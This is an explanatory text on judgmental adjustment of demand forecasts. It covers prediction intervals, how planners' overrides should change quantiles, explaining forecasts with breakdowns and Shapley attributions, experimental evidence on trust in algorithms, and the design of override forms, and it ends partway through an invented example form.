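Using scenarios to show uncertainty can make decisions worse. In an experiment reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), participants made production decisions further from the optimum when they received scenarios with the sales history than when they received the history alone.

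### How people misread intervals

A plain bar doesn't show that sales near its middle are more likely than sales near its ends. For the demand in the order example, the chance of selling between 95 and 105 units is 20%. The chance is 12% for the top 10 units of the 80% interval and 1.4% for the top 10 units of a 99% interval. Treating all the values as equally likely is therefore a bigger mistake when the interval is wider. A planner who does this and stocks up to the point three-quarters of the way along the 80% interval will stock 113 units, which happens to be right. With the 95% interval she will stock 120. Using shading or dots instead of a plain bar makes this mistake less likely.

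People can also mistake the end of an interval for a different quantity. Fernandes and colleagues mention readers of weather forecasts who see the lower end of the range for the day's highest temperature and think it is the night's lowest. A demand planner could similarly take 74 to 126 to mean 74 in an ordinary week and 126 with a promotion. In a pilot study by Fernandes and colleagues, some participants treated labels that marked a bus as late as extra information about its uncertainty. The predictions already allowed for the delay, so the researchers removed the labels.

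A planner may take a wide interval as a sign of a poor model and prefer a colleague who sounds certain. LeClerc's results are mildly encouraging, since admitting uncertainty raised trust, but his students saw a single probability rather than a range such as 40 to 160, so the results don't show how planners would react to wide intervals. A company can show the planner how often past intervals of that width contained the outcome. If they were meant to contain it 80% of the time and did, she has reason to trust the width, but if they contained it 98% of the time, she is right to object that they are too wide.

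People tend to draw ranges that are too narrow. According to *Human judgment*, another chapter of the same textbook, they probably ignore or discount extreme cases, and the bias has been hard to remove. If demand is normally distributed, an 80% interval that is half as wide as it should be will contain actual demand only 48% of the time. The chapter cites research from 2010 in which making people assign probabilities to extreme outcomes reduced the bias. A planner could, for example, fill in a screen with the chance of selling fewer than 60 units, 60 to 80, and so on up to more than 140, and would then have to enter a number for both extremes.

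### Carrying an override into the distribution

If a planner changes the point forecast and the software leaves the quantiles unchanged, the final forecast may fall outside its own interval, such as a forecast of 130 with an interval that ends at 126. How the quantiles should change depends on what the planner knows. In the table, the model's distribution has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the planner learns of an event that the model's forecast does not include.

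| What the planner knows | New mean | New standard deviation | New 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 20 | 113 |
| The event will add exactly 30 units | 130 | 20 | 143 |
| The event will add about 30, with a standard deviation of 15 | 130 | 25 | 147 |
| The same event has a 60% chance of happening | 118 | 27 | 137 |

If the planner knows that an event will add exactly 30 to sales, the software can move every quantile up by 30, but she rarely knows the exact effect. When her estimate has errors independent of the model's, the variances add, so standard deviations of 20 for the model and 15 for her estimate combine to 25. If the event may not happen, the software should take the quantiles from a mixture of two distributions, one with the event and one without. Moving the old 75% quantile up by the expected effect of 18 would give 131, which is too low. For a promotion that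 raises sales by 30%, the software should multiply each quantile by 1.3, which widens the interval and puts the 75% quantile at about 148.

An override can also justify a narrower interval. Suppose demand from one wholesale customer has a standard deviation of 16 units and demand from everybody else has one of 12, giving a combined standard deviation of 20. Once the wholesale customer confirms an order, only the standard deviation of 12 remains, and the margin for the 75% quantile drops from 13.5 units to 8.

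Asking planners for a standard deviation brings back the problem of ranges that are too narrow, so the company should check their answers against its records. It can apply the conformal method to past final forecasts with similar overrides. It should keep the signs of the errors because, at the manufacturers described earlier, forecasts that planners had raised typically ended up 9.4% too high. An interval around such a forecast should therefore extend further below it than above it. Few items have enough overrides for this method, so the company may have to pool percentage errors across many items.

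The system should store the model's original quantiles as well as the final ones, because an override can make one quantile more accurate and another less accurate. In the festival week, the planner raised the iced tea forecast from 80 bottles to 95. If the software had moved all the quantiles up by 15, the pinball loss would have fallen from 10 to 2.5 at the median and risen from 0.5 to 2 at the 90% quantile. A store that stocked to the 90% quantile would have gained nothing from her override that week, since the model's 105 bottles already covered the 100 sold.

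## Explaining how a forecast was produced

A planner who sees a forecast of 120 units for a week with a promotion needs to know whether the forecast already includes the promotion, and she can't tell from the number alone. Suppose she expects the promotion to add 45 units. If nobody has entered it in the model's data, she should raise the forecast to about 165. If the forecast already includes it, adding 45 counts the same sales twice.

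Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, illustrates the problem with a 1954 example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical model predicts whether a person will go to the cinema, and then the person breaks a leg. Someone who knows about the broken leg can safely override the prediction, but only if the model has not already accounted for the injury.

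*Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning* (Zhu, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with demand planners. The planners wanted to know why a system made a particular prediction and how changing an input would affect it. They also wanted a way to check their hunches about what drives demand for their products.

### Kinds of explanation

The table shows what different explanations might look like for the forecast of 120.

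| Kind of explanation | What the planner might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Used: past sales, price, promotion calendar. Not used: weather, local events | How much each input changed the forecast |
| Breakdown | Level and trend 90, season 0, promotion +40, price −10 | Why the promotion counts for 40 |
| Feature attribution | Average forecast 100, promotion +30, price −10 | What the forecast would be without the promotion |
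| Similar past cases | The last three promotions sold 112, 131 and 118 units | Whether this week differs from those |
| Track record | Average error of 14 units in the last 20 promotion weeks | Anything specific to this week |

The list of inputs is the simplest of these and has some of the best evidence behind it. It reduced people's errors in the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues described earlier. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (Feddersen and Cleophas, 2024) also cites a 2022 case study by Vössing and colleagues in which an interface that listed the inputs led to better adjustments. The list should include the obvious things the model does not use, because the planner is looking for those. It can still mislead her if the model has learned little from a listed input. For example, a new flavour may have a promotion calendar but no past promotions.

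Past cases and track records don't describe how the model works, but they help a planner judge whether its forecast is reasonable. If three past promotions sold between 112 and 131 units, a forecast of 165 looks high, regardless of the factors the model used. A track record is less useful when the planner has private information. For example, an average error of 14 units in past promotion weeks is no reason to trust the forecast if a competitor next door has just closed.

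### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the difference between one forecast and the average forecast. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. It works like this:

1. Start from the model's average forecast, as if nothing were known about the week.
2. Reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much each changes the expected forecast.
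3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the changes for each input.

In the example the average forecast is 100. Revealing the promotion first raises it to 130, and revealing the week's slightly higher price then lowers it to 120. In the other order, the price lowers it to 90 and the promotion raises it to 120. The promotion adds 30 and the price takes away 10 either way, so

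100 + 30 − 10 = 120.

The order matters when one input changes the effect of another. Suppose the higher price also makes the promotion less attractive, and the forecast with both is only 110. The promotion now adds 30 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, while the price subtracts 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. The averages are +25 and −15, which still add up to the forecast (100 + 25 − 15 = 110). Ten inputs can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so software samples some of them or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

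Companies can calculate how much each input contributed to the forecasts of models they already have. *Interpreting direct sales' demand forecasts using SHAP values* does this for a direct sales company using SHAP, a common method. Its results don't show whether planners made better changes to the forecasts after seeing these contributions.

In this example, the forecast without the promotion would have been 80, not the 90 that a planner might infer from "promotion +30". The average of 100 already includes some promotion weeks. If one week in four has a promotion and each promotion adds 40 units, promotions contribute 10 units to the average, and the +30 is the rest of this week's promotion effect. Without a promotion this week, the explanation would have shown −10 instead.

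This affects the override. The planner expects the promotion to add 45 units compared with no promotion, and the forecast already includes 40 on the same basis, so she should add 5. If she compares her 45 with the attribution of 30, she will add 15 instead. The breakdown in the table gives the right comparison because it measures the promotion against a week without one. If a system shows only attributions, she can get the 40 by rerunning the model without the promotion and subtracting the new forecast from the original. Rerunning the model also answers the interviewed planners' question about changing an input.

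### Why an attribution is not a causal effect

The 40 units are the extra sales the model associates with a promotion, which can differ from the extra sales the promotion causes. For example, a store might promote iced tea only in hot weeks, when the heat alone adds 25 bottles to sales. If the promotion adds another 15, promotion weeks sell 40 more bottles than other weeks, and a model without weather data would attribute all 40 to the promotion.

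The forecasts will be good as long as promotions and hot weather keep coinciding. But a manager who moves the promotion to a cold week, expecting to sell 40 extra bottles, will sell only 15 extra. A planner who knows from experience that promotions add about 15 bottles may see that the model adds 40 and lower the forecast by 25. In a hot week, her forecast will be too low, because the heat will add the other 25 sales. She should make that change only if she knows the week will be cold.

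Feddersen and Cleophas give two similar examples for prices. If a retailer raised prices in the past because it expected strong demand, a model may learn that higher prices go with higher sales. If a product's price falls only during promotions, a small discount can appear to reduce sales because the model compares it with larger discounts in other promotions. They warn against basing pricing decisions on such estimates.

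### Models built to be readable

Attribution methods explain an already trained model. Feddersen and Cleophas object that these methods take a lot of computing and oversimplify what a complex model does. They instead propose a model that calculates each forecast by adding up separate parts, so the breakdown on the screen is the calculation itself.

Their hierarchical neural additive model forecasts daily sales as

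forecast = level + the sum of (coefficient × input) over the inputs.

One neural network estimates the level from past data and fixed facts such as the product and store. For each input that may have its own effect, such as the weekday, price, promotion or holiday, another network estimates a separate coefficient for each day. The developer puts these inputs in order, and each coefficient may depend only on its own input and earlier ones. With the weekday first and the promotion later, the model can learn that a promotion adds 6 bottles on a Saturday and 3 on a Tuesday. The model always attributes Saturday's extra 3 bottles to the promotion, whereas Shapley values would divide them between the promotion and the weekday.

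Feddersen and Cleophas compared the model with exponential smoothing and with a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a more flexible neural network that is much harder to interpret. The table gives the average absolute error, with each item's error divided by the standard deviation of its sales to make items comparable.

| Sales data | Items | Readable model | Temporal Fusion Transformer | Exponential smoothing |
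|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 221 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.748 |
| Favorita, a grocer in Ecuador | 287 | 0.430 | 0.413 | 0.591 |
| A medium-sized retailer | 193 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.647 |

The readable model had 5% less error than the transformer on the Walmart data, 4% more on the Favorita data and practically the same on the third dataset. So using the readable model meant losing little accuracy here, but the researchers chose items with high and steady sales, and the results may not extend to items that sell a few units a month.

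The additive form has some limits. In one example from Favorita, sales stayed high on a day with no scheduled promotion that fell between promotion days. The transformer forecast this correctly. The readable model could not include any promotion effect that day, because it multiplies the promotion coefficient by zero when no promotion is scheduled. It also tended to forecast poorly after rapid changes in the level of sales. The model is only partly readable, since an opaque network still sets the coefficients. A planner can see that the promotion adds 6 bottles to the forecast but not why the network produced that number.

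### What an explanation should change

An explanation supports appropriate reliance if it leads planners to follow the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. An explanation that raises trust in every forecast also makes planners more likely to follow the wrong ones.

In an invented example, a planner reviews 100 forecasts. In 80 of them the model has missed nothing, and overriding the forecast adds 10 units of error on average. In the other 20 the model has missed an event she knows about, and overriding the forecast removes 30 units. One explanation reassures her that the model is sophisticated and well tested. Another lists the events included in the forecast.

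| | No explanation | Reassurance | List of events counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts she keeps when nothing is missing | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Forecasts she keeps when an event is missing | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Forecasts she keeps overall | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| Total forecast value added | +40 units | −40 units | +320 units |

A company that measured success by how often planners accept the forecast would choose the reassurance, even though it turns the small gain from the planner's overrides into a loss. With the list of events, she accepts fewer forecasts, but her overrides produce a much larger gain.

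Reassuring planners can still reduce errors if the model seldom misses anything. If 95 forecasts were complete and 5 incomplete, and planners kept the same habits, reassurance would improve forecast value added from −290 units to −160. But leaving every forecast unchanged would bring it to zero, so the company would do better still without the review.

In daily work it is hard to tell when a model was right, because a good forecast can miss through bad luck. A company can avoid this problem by running a practice exercise on past weeks. The company removes a known promotion from the model's inputs for some items, leaves it in for others, and checks whether planners who see the explanation add the promotion's effect only to the forecasts that lack it.

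### Experiments with forecasts

Most forecasting experiments on explanations have measured whether people accept the forecasts. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system), gave 116 business students in Turkey 30 charts of what they presented as real stock prices. Each chart came with a point forecast, a 95% interval and an explanation, and students could change either the point forecast or the interval. The explanations were either short or about four lines long, and worded either confidently ("certainly") or tentatively ("may have"). The researchers expected long explanations and confident ones to persuade students to leave more forecasts unchanged.

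Neither expectation held. Students changed between 41% and 45% of the point forecasts in every group, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the intervals, the effect of the explanation's length depended on its wording, but it was small and not very consistent. Students made the smallest changes to interval width when the explanation was long and confident (14% on average, against 16% or 17% in the other groups), but they changed intervals least often when it was short and tentative. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether having one made a difference.

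The researchers also asked 47 of the students how helpful each explanation was:

| Rating of the explanation | Point forecasts changed | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 19.8% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% |

Gönül and colleagues conclude that what matters is how informative people find an explanation. But the influence may equally run the other way, since students who already agreed with a forecast had reason to rate its explanation as helpful. The series were also artificial, and the forecasts came from a form of exponential smoothing that extends the recent level and trend. One explanation attributed a rise in price to a new government subsidy, but the method used no information about subsidies. Explanations like this could persuade students without helping them find out what the model had taken into account.

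Other experiments tested the effect of explaining how the algorithm worked. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues explained a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm to some participants, who understood it better than the others did but valued its advice less, used it less and performed worse. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the algorithm's simplicity was responsible by varying its complexity in laboratory experiments while keeping the advice identical.

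The working paper that preceded it, *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), describes one experiment in detail. Online participants saw ten periods of demand for each of ten products and forecast the next period. They then received an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. Demand varied randomly around a constant mean, so the best forecast was the average of the ten periods. A neural network the researchers had trained on 100,000 similar histories produced the same forecasts as the average. The researchers told one group only that an algorithm had made the forecast, another that the forecast was an average, and a third that it came from a neural network, with an outline of how such networks work.

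| | No explanation | Explained as an average | Explained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 171 | 171 | 167 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Average distance from mean demand, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The group that best understood the algorithm used it least, and its forecasts had 21% higher error than those of the group given no explanation. Explaining the neural network led people to give its advice more weight, but the improvement in their accuracy was too small to rule out chance. Every group would have been more accurate if it had copied the algorithm's forecasts, which had an error of 66.

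Participants who considered the algorithm too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, whereas finding it too complex made no clear difference. This fits the earlier finding that people expect a lot of anything called AI. An honest description of a good simple model, such as exponential smoothing, may therefore discourage planners from using it. Showing planners how the simple model compares with a complex one on their own items might be a better response than hiding the method.

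The algorithm in the experiment was optimal and participants had no private information, so more reliance was always better. The experiment therefore could not test whether people override a forecast when it is wrong. Telling people that a neural network made the forecast might raise their reliance just as much in a week when the forecast has failed to account for a festival. Haubitz and colleagues suggest further research on situations where the person and the algorithm have complementary information.

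Feddersen's 2024 experiment used displays closer to a planner's screen. Online workers adjusted forecasts of real Walmart sales using one of three designs. The opaque design showed only the forecast. The transparent design divided it into trend level, weekly cycle, yearly cycle and events, and the adjustable design also let people change each of these parts. Showing the parts reduced harmful adjustments and made adjustments less erratic. When people could also change the parts, their adjustments varied widely and harmed the forecasts more overall than in either of the other designs.

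One possible reason is that each change a person makes can add random error. If the error in each change has a standard deviation of 10 units, independent changes to four parts produce a combined error with a standard deviation of 20 units. Working part by part can also help, though. Feddersen and Cleophas describe a 1990 study in which students used software to identify and remove the trend in a series, then look for the seasonal pattern. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured human forecasts. But those students were building forecasts from scratch with guidance, whereas the online workers were changing parts that an algorithm had already estimated. It seems safer for a system to show the breakdown and accept a single override with a reason.

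Satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing a display. Participants in Feddersen's experiment were most satisfied with the opaque design, and their responses suggested that the breakdown could overwhelm people without training. By contrast, 95% of the 450 students surveyed by Haubitz and colleagues wanted to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. When students from the same class then chose which spare parts to stock, those who received an explanation followed the algorithm's optimal advice less often.

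### Persuasion and forced deliberation

The clearest tests of what happens when a model is wrong come from classification and choice tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants received advice, with or without explanations, from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and they were no more accurate than with the advice alone.

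The answers in these tasks were either right or wrong, whereas a demand forecast can be off by 5% or 50%, and a planner can move it part of the way towards their own estimate. The risk probably carries over to forecasting, because a bad forecast can also come with a sensible-looking list of reasons. For example, "Promotion +30, price −10" looks equally convincing when the forecast is wrong because nobody entered that week's festival into the system.

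A different approach makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its recommendation, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

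Making a forecast before seeing the algorithm's is not enough to make people use its advice well. Participants in the experiment by Haubitz and colleagues all did this, and they still gave good advice too little weight. A planner may find it more useful to write down what she knows about the week than to commit to a number. She could note "street festival on Saturday" before opening the forecast, then look for the festival in the list of inputs. She has a reason to change the forecast if the festival is missing, and to leave it alone if the festival is listed.

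## Collecting overrides from planners

A planner who finds that the street festival is missing from the model's inputs still has to record her change to the forecast. The simplest screen has one box for a new number. If she replaces the model's 80 bottles with 95, the company learns how many she expects to sell but not why, and it can't tell whether the festival accounts for the whole difference.

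### Five things a planner can enter

Companies can ask planners for the same knowledge in several ways, and the differences become clear when the model runs again after the planner has finished. In the table, the planner makes her change on Tuesday, and new data raise the model forecast from 80 to 90 on Wednesday.

| What the planner enters | Iced tea example | Final forecast after the rerun | Main weakness |
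|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement number | 95 | 95 | Combines all her reasons in one figure |
| Percentage change | +19% | 107 | Has little effect when the forecast is close to zero |
| Effect of one named event | Festival, +15 bottles | 105 | She has to separate the event from ordinary sales |
| Choice of model | The version with a summer peak | Whatever that model produces | Cannot describe a one-off event |
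| Fact for the model | Street festival on Saturday | Depends on what the model learned from past festivals | Adds nothing if the history contains no similar event |

If the planner entered her override as a replacement number, a rerun that raises the forecast by 10 bottles cuts her adjustment from 15 bottles to 5, though nobody chose to reduce it. A percentage or an event effect keeps its size relative to the new forecast. But if the forecast rose because a colleague had entered the festival in the calendar, adding another 15 bottles would count the festival twice. Software can catch this only if she named the festival in her override.

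A percentage override suits a promotion that covers many stores of different sizes. A 30% increase adds 6 bottles in a store that sells 20 and 60 in a store that sells 200, while a fixed increase of 15 bottles would be too much for the smaller store and too little for the larger one.

### Asking only for what the model lacks

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compare the usual method of asking people for a direct forecast with their own method of asking for a "private information adjustment". This is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm lacks. In both cases, an algorithm uses the answer as an input, so the person doesn't have the final say.

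Asking a planner only for the effect of her private information introduces less random error than asking for a whole forecast and subtracting the model's. Suppose her errors have a standard deviation of 20 units when she judges ordinary sales from the history and 10 units when she estimates the effect of her private information, and the two errors are independent. The error variance is then 10² = 100 if the company asks only for the effect, but 20² + 10² = 500 if it subtracts the model's forecast from hers, because the difference contains both errors.

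Software can scale down each answer to allow for this noise. With the best scaling, the variance of the remaining error is

private information variance × noise variance ÷ (private information variance + noise variance).

The table gives the standard deviation of the remaining error for different planners. It leaves out the ordinary randomness of sales, which is the same for both questions.

| Planner's error on ordinary sales | Planner's error on private information | Asked for the effect | Asked for a whole forecast |
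|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 17.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 9.5 | 24.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 21.2 | 23.1 |

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the same pattern holds in their models. The two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows as people use the algorithm's data less consistently, and shrinks as they use their private information less consistently. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

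Asking only for the effect also leaves the planner with nothing to average, so she has less opportunity to apply the constant weighting described in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. But she can answer properly only if she knows what the model uses, so the screen needs to show the list of inputs described earlier.

In an experiment, Goodwin (2000) tested three ways of helping people use statistical forecasts when special events were coming. Asking for an adjustment instead of a revised forecast was the least successful. This does not necessarily contradict the result above, because Ibrahim, Kim and Tong asked for a narrower adjustment, while Goodwin's could include anything, such as a feeling that recent sales were rising. The wording of the question may therefore matter more than whether the planner enters a difference or a total, though neither experiment compared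 a revised forecast with both kinds of adjustment.

### Explicit requests and recorded reasons

Goodwin's other two methods improved accuracy. In one, the statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it. In the other, the person had to record a reason for the change. Both are easy to add to a review screen.

Extra steps probably work by making an override slightly more trouble. A planner who knows about a festival will click twice and type a line, but she may not bother for a 2% change. This can discourage useful overrides, since small downward changes helped at the manufacturers discussed earlier. A company that adds an extra step should check which kinds of override become rarer.

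A reason can also be worthless. Fildes and Goodwin illustrate how easily forecasters explain random movements after the fact. A forecaster might say that customers stocked up this year because they expected a price rise, but didn't stock up before last year's price rise because interest rates were high. A planner could enter either explanation as the reason for an override. "Customer confirmed an extra order of 200 by email on 3 June" is better than "strong demand expected" because a colleague can check it.

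Fildes and Goodwin nevertheless see cataloguing planners' reasons for overrides as the first step towards fewer changes in the wrong direction. They estimate that removing half of the wrong-direction increases at the three manufacturers would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. They also looked for evidence that planners had misjudged when promotions would take effect, but found none.

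Planners' reasons for overrides are easier to count when they choose from a short menu of event types. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015), in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, cite an earlier survey in which forecasters mostly adjusted for promotions, advertising and price changes. They also adjusted for supply limits, and around 20% listed holidays and weather. A menu of these events would cover many overrides, and planners could give their evidence in a free-text line.

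### Choosing a model or adding an event to it

A planner may know about a lasting sales pattern, such as a product selling mainly in summer, even when the sales history is too short to show it. Choosing a model with a seasonal pattern would let her enter this knowledge once instead of changing 52 weekly forecasts by hand.

In *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of choice with almost 700 participants, including forecasting practitioners. Some chose a model directly. Others decided whether a series had a trend and whether it was seasonal, and their answers determined the model. People's choices performed about as well as a standard statistical selection rule, or better, and avoided the worst model more often. Combining human and statistical selections was more accurate than using either alone. The task suits people because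 they only have to recognise a pattern, without turning it into a number.

Planners can also change a model by giving it a new input. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, calls this judgmental model tuning and studied it at a British retailer, where planners could add special events to the model as variables. Tuning takes less mental effort than estimating an event's effect, because the model estimates it, and one added variable can serve many products. The planners could identify important events, but they added events inconsistently and too often, and tuning was less effective than Sroginis had expected.

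Adding too many events harms a model because it will estimate some effect for each of them. Suppose sales happened to be 12 units above normal in the one week when roadworks closed a nearby street. If a planner adds "roadworks" as a variable, the model can attribute all 12 units to the roadworks and add 12 to the forecast the next time the street closes. The software could exclude a new event from the model until it has occurred several times, or show the planner how uncertain its estimated effect is.

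### What planners do with promotion information

Planners usually have plenty of information about a promotion, much of it of doubtful value. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (revised 2019) asked participants to adjust baseline forecasts, which leave out promotional effects, for forthcoming promotions. The software resembled what companies use and showed statistics and written statements, some favourable to the promotion and some not.

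Participants sensibly weighed favourable statements against unfavourable ones. They also responded to the amount of information, although each extra item had less effect than the one before. The size and timing of the last promotion strongly influenced them, even though both were irrelevant to the task. Overall, they underestimated the effects of the promotions.

Relying on the last promotion can also mislead planners when normal sales have changed. Fildes and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which forecasters looked for the most similar past event and copied its total sales rather than its increase over normal sales. Suppose the last promotion sold 150 units when normal sales were 100, and normal sales have since risen to 140. Copying the total gives a forecast of 150, an increase of only 10. Applying the earlier increase of 50 units gives 190, and applying it as 50% gives 210. A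 field for the event's effect makes the planner think about the increase. The system can calculate that increase for several past promotions instead of showing only the latest peak.

The participants' estimates were too low, whereas planners at real manufacturers raised their forecasts too much. This may be because the participants had no sales colleagues pressing for a higher number, or because the baseline they saw held their forecasts down. Either way, a company shouldn't assume from the field studies that every promotion estimate needs cutting.

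Sroginis ran similar experiments modelled on the retailer's planning process. In the first, which she published with Fildes and Kourentzes in 2023, participants received promotional details, market research and overly positive statements that she calls hype. They mostly stayed close to the model's numbers but also reacted to the hype. Although they had too much information, they showed some ability to pick out what was useful.

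In the follow-up experiment, the software helped participants break the written information into parts. Their forecasts became more accurate, and they made fewer and smaller adjustments in every version of the task. Sroginis suggests that this could counter optimism.

Considering each part of a message separately can help a planner decide what to adjust for. For example, a sales team might write, "The supplier's coupon is in Thursday's paper, the brand has been growing all year, and everyone here is certain it will be a record summer." The coupon is a new event, so the planner estimates its effect. The growth is already in the sales history, and the team's certainty gives her nothing she can use. If she had to respond to the whole message with one number, she might raise it because of all three statements.

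This result is more encouraging than that of Feddersen's experiment, in which people made forecasts worse by adjusting their separate parts. Participants in Sroginis's follow-up instead divided up the news, where a person may have something to add.

### How much freedom to allow

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the follow-up to the 2015 studies, Dietvorst and his co-authors tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and the rules for changing the model's forecasts varied between groups. The table shows how many chose the model.

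| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Laboratory study (288 people) | Online study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any size, but only for 10 of the 20 students | 73% | Not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised acceptance from 47% to 68%, though a change that small hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5 percentiles. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by only 5.0 percentiles on average when the limit was 10, and by 1.3 when it was 2. In a separate study, the same freedom to adjust raised acceptance of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, so the effect isn't limited to algorithms.

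In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts under assigned rules, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. People who could change the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied than those who could not, and those limited to changes of 10 percentiles were no less satisfied than those with no limit. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles among people who chose limited changes and 20.3 among those who chose unlimited ones. People who chose to use the model unchanged had an average error of 18.2, too close to the limited-change group's to tell the two apart. Because people chose their own methods, these differences may partly reflect who chose each one, but participants randomly offered the limited option also did better than those offered the unlimited one.

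The participants had no private information, so limiting how far they could move from the model's forecasts could only help. Dietvorst and his co-authors say that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't, and that a study of professionals would be especially informative.

An invented example shows the harm a limit on overrides can do when planners have private information. The model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 units. In 95 of 100 overrides, the planner knows nothing new and moves the forecast 20 units in an arbitrary direction. In the other five, she knows about an event that will add 100 units and raises the forecast by exactly that amount. The company can allow all overrides, cap every change at 10 units, or allow changes of more than 10 units only with evidence that a colleague can check.

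| Total forecast value added | No limit | Hard limit of 10 units | More than 10 units with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 overrides without information | −703 | −190 | −190 |
| 5 overrides with information | +420 | +50 | +420 |
| All 100 | −283 | −140 | +230 |

Halving the size of arbitrary changes removes almost three-quarters of their harm, so even a loose cap protects well against noise. But capping the override for a festival loses 74 units of improvement. With these numbers, a hard limit does better than no limit only if fewer than about one override in 15 concerns a real event. The third policy does best because the example assumes that only well-founded changes pass the check. In practice, a colleague will approve some bad changes, and the delay may discourage planners from requesting some good ones.

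Letting people correct a system can lower their opinion of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review a simulated system that located objects in photographs. Some only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes it drew. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, although its accuracy was the same. Telling participants that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. Making corrections had no such effect when the task was to edit a list of words that indicate a paragraph's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion.

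This differs from the percentile experiments, where people who could change the forecasts had a higher opinion of the model. One possible reason is that the people correcting boxes saw every mistake, whereas the forecasters learned only their average error. Demand planning falls between the two, because planners eventually learn from sales which forecasts were wrong, but only after they have made their changes.

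Planners also need to see what happens to their input. Honeycutt and colleagues review research on group decisions, which found that people trusted a decision more when the group considered their views, and less when it asked for their views and then ignored them. If a planner enters +15 and the software reduces this to +9 because her past increases were too large, the screen should show both figures and the reason.

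### Showing planners their own record

Fildes and Goodwin recommend reviewing what went wrong after a large error, to improve quality rather than assign blame. They also want software to keep a history of events that planners can consult when something similar happens. Their advice is based on observing companies, not on a trial.

A personal score such as "7 of your last 10 overrides helped" is weak evidence of a planner's skill. A planner whose changes are as likely to harm as to help still has a 17% chance of seven or more successes in ten. In a team of 20 such planners, three or four would be expected to look skilled. A planner whose overrides help 60% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of four or fewer successes, and a low score might lead her to stop making changes the company needs.

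The company needs about 150 overrides to have an 80% chance of telling a planner who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing, with a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for the better planner. At three overrides a week, that takes almost a year. Average forecast value added is uncertain too. If it varies between overrides with a standard deviation of 20 units, the average of 16 overrides has a standard error of 5, so a planner who adds nothing could easily score +4.

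Frequent scores may also encourage people to react to the last error. Planners usually do better the month after their worst one, because part of a very bad month is bad luck. A manager who spoke to them in between may credit the conversation for the improvement.

A more useful display groups overrides by kind. A planner who reads "Your 40 increases for promotions were 12% too high on average" can see what to change, which a single score does not show. Each average should appear with a range and the number of cases, and results based on only a few overrides are better pooled across the team. The display should also include the forecasts the planner left alone, because otherwise she will see mostly the cases where she already distrusted the model.

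### A completed override form

The form below is an invented example for the iced tea. The model forecasts 80 bottles for each of the two weeks. The planner fills in the first seven rows, and the software calculates the last.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Supplier's coupon in the local newspaper: buy two bottles, get one free |
| Already in the model? | No. The promotion calendar shows nothing for these dates |
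| Evidence | Supplier's email of 2 June. The last three coupons at this store added 18, 31 and 23 bottles in their first week |
| Expected effect if it happens | +24 bottles in the first week, +8 in the second |
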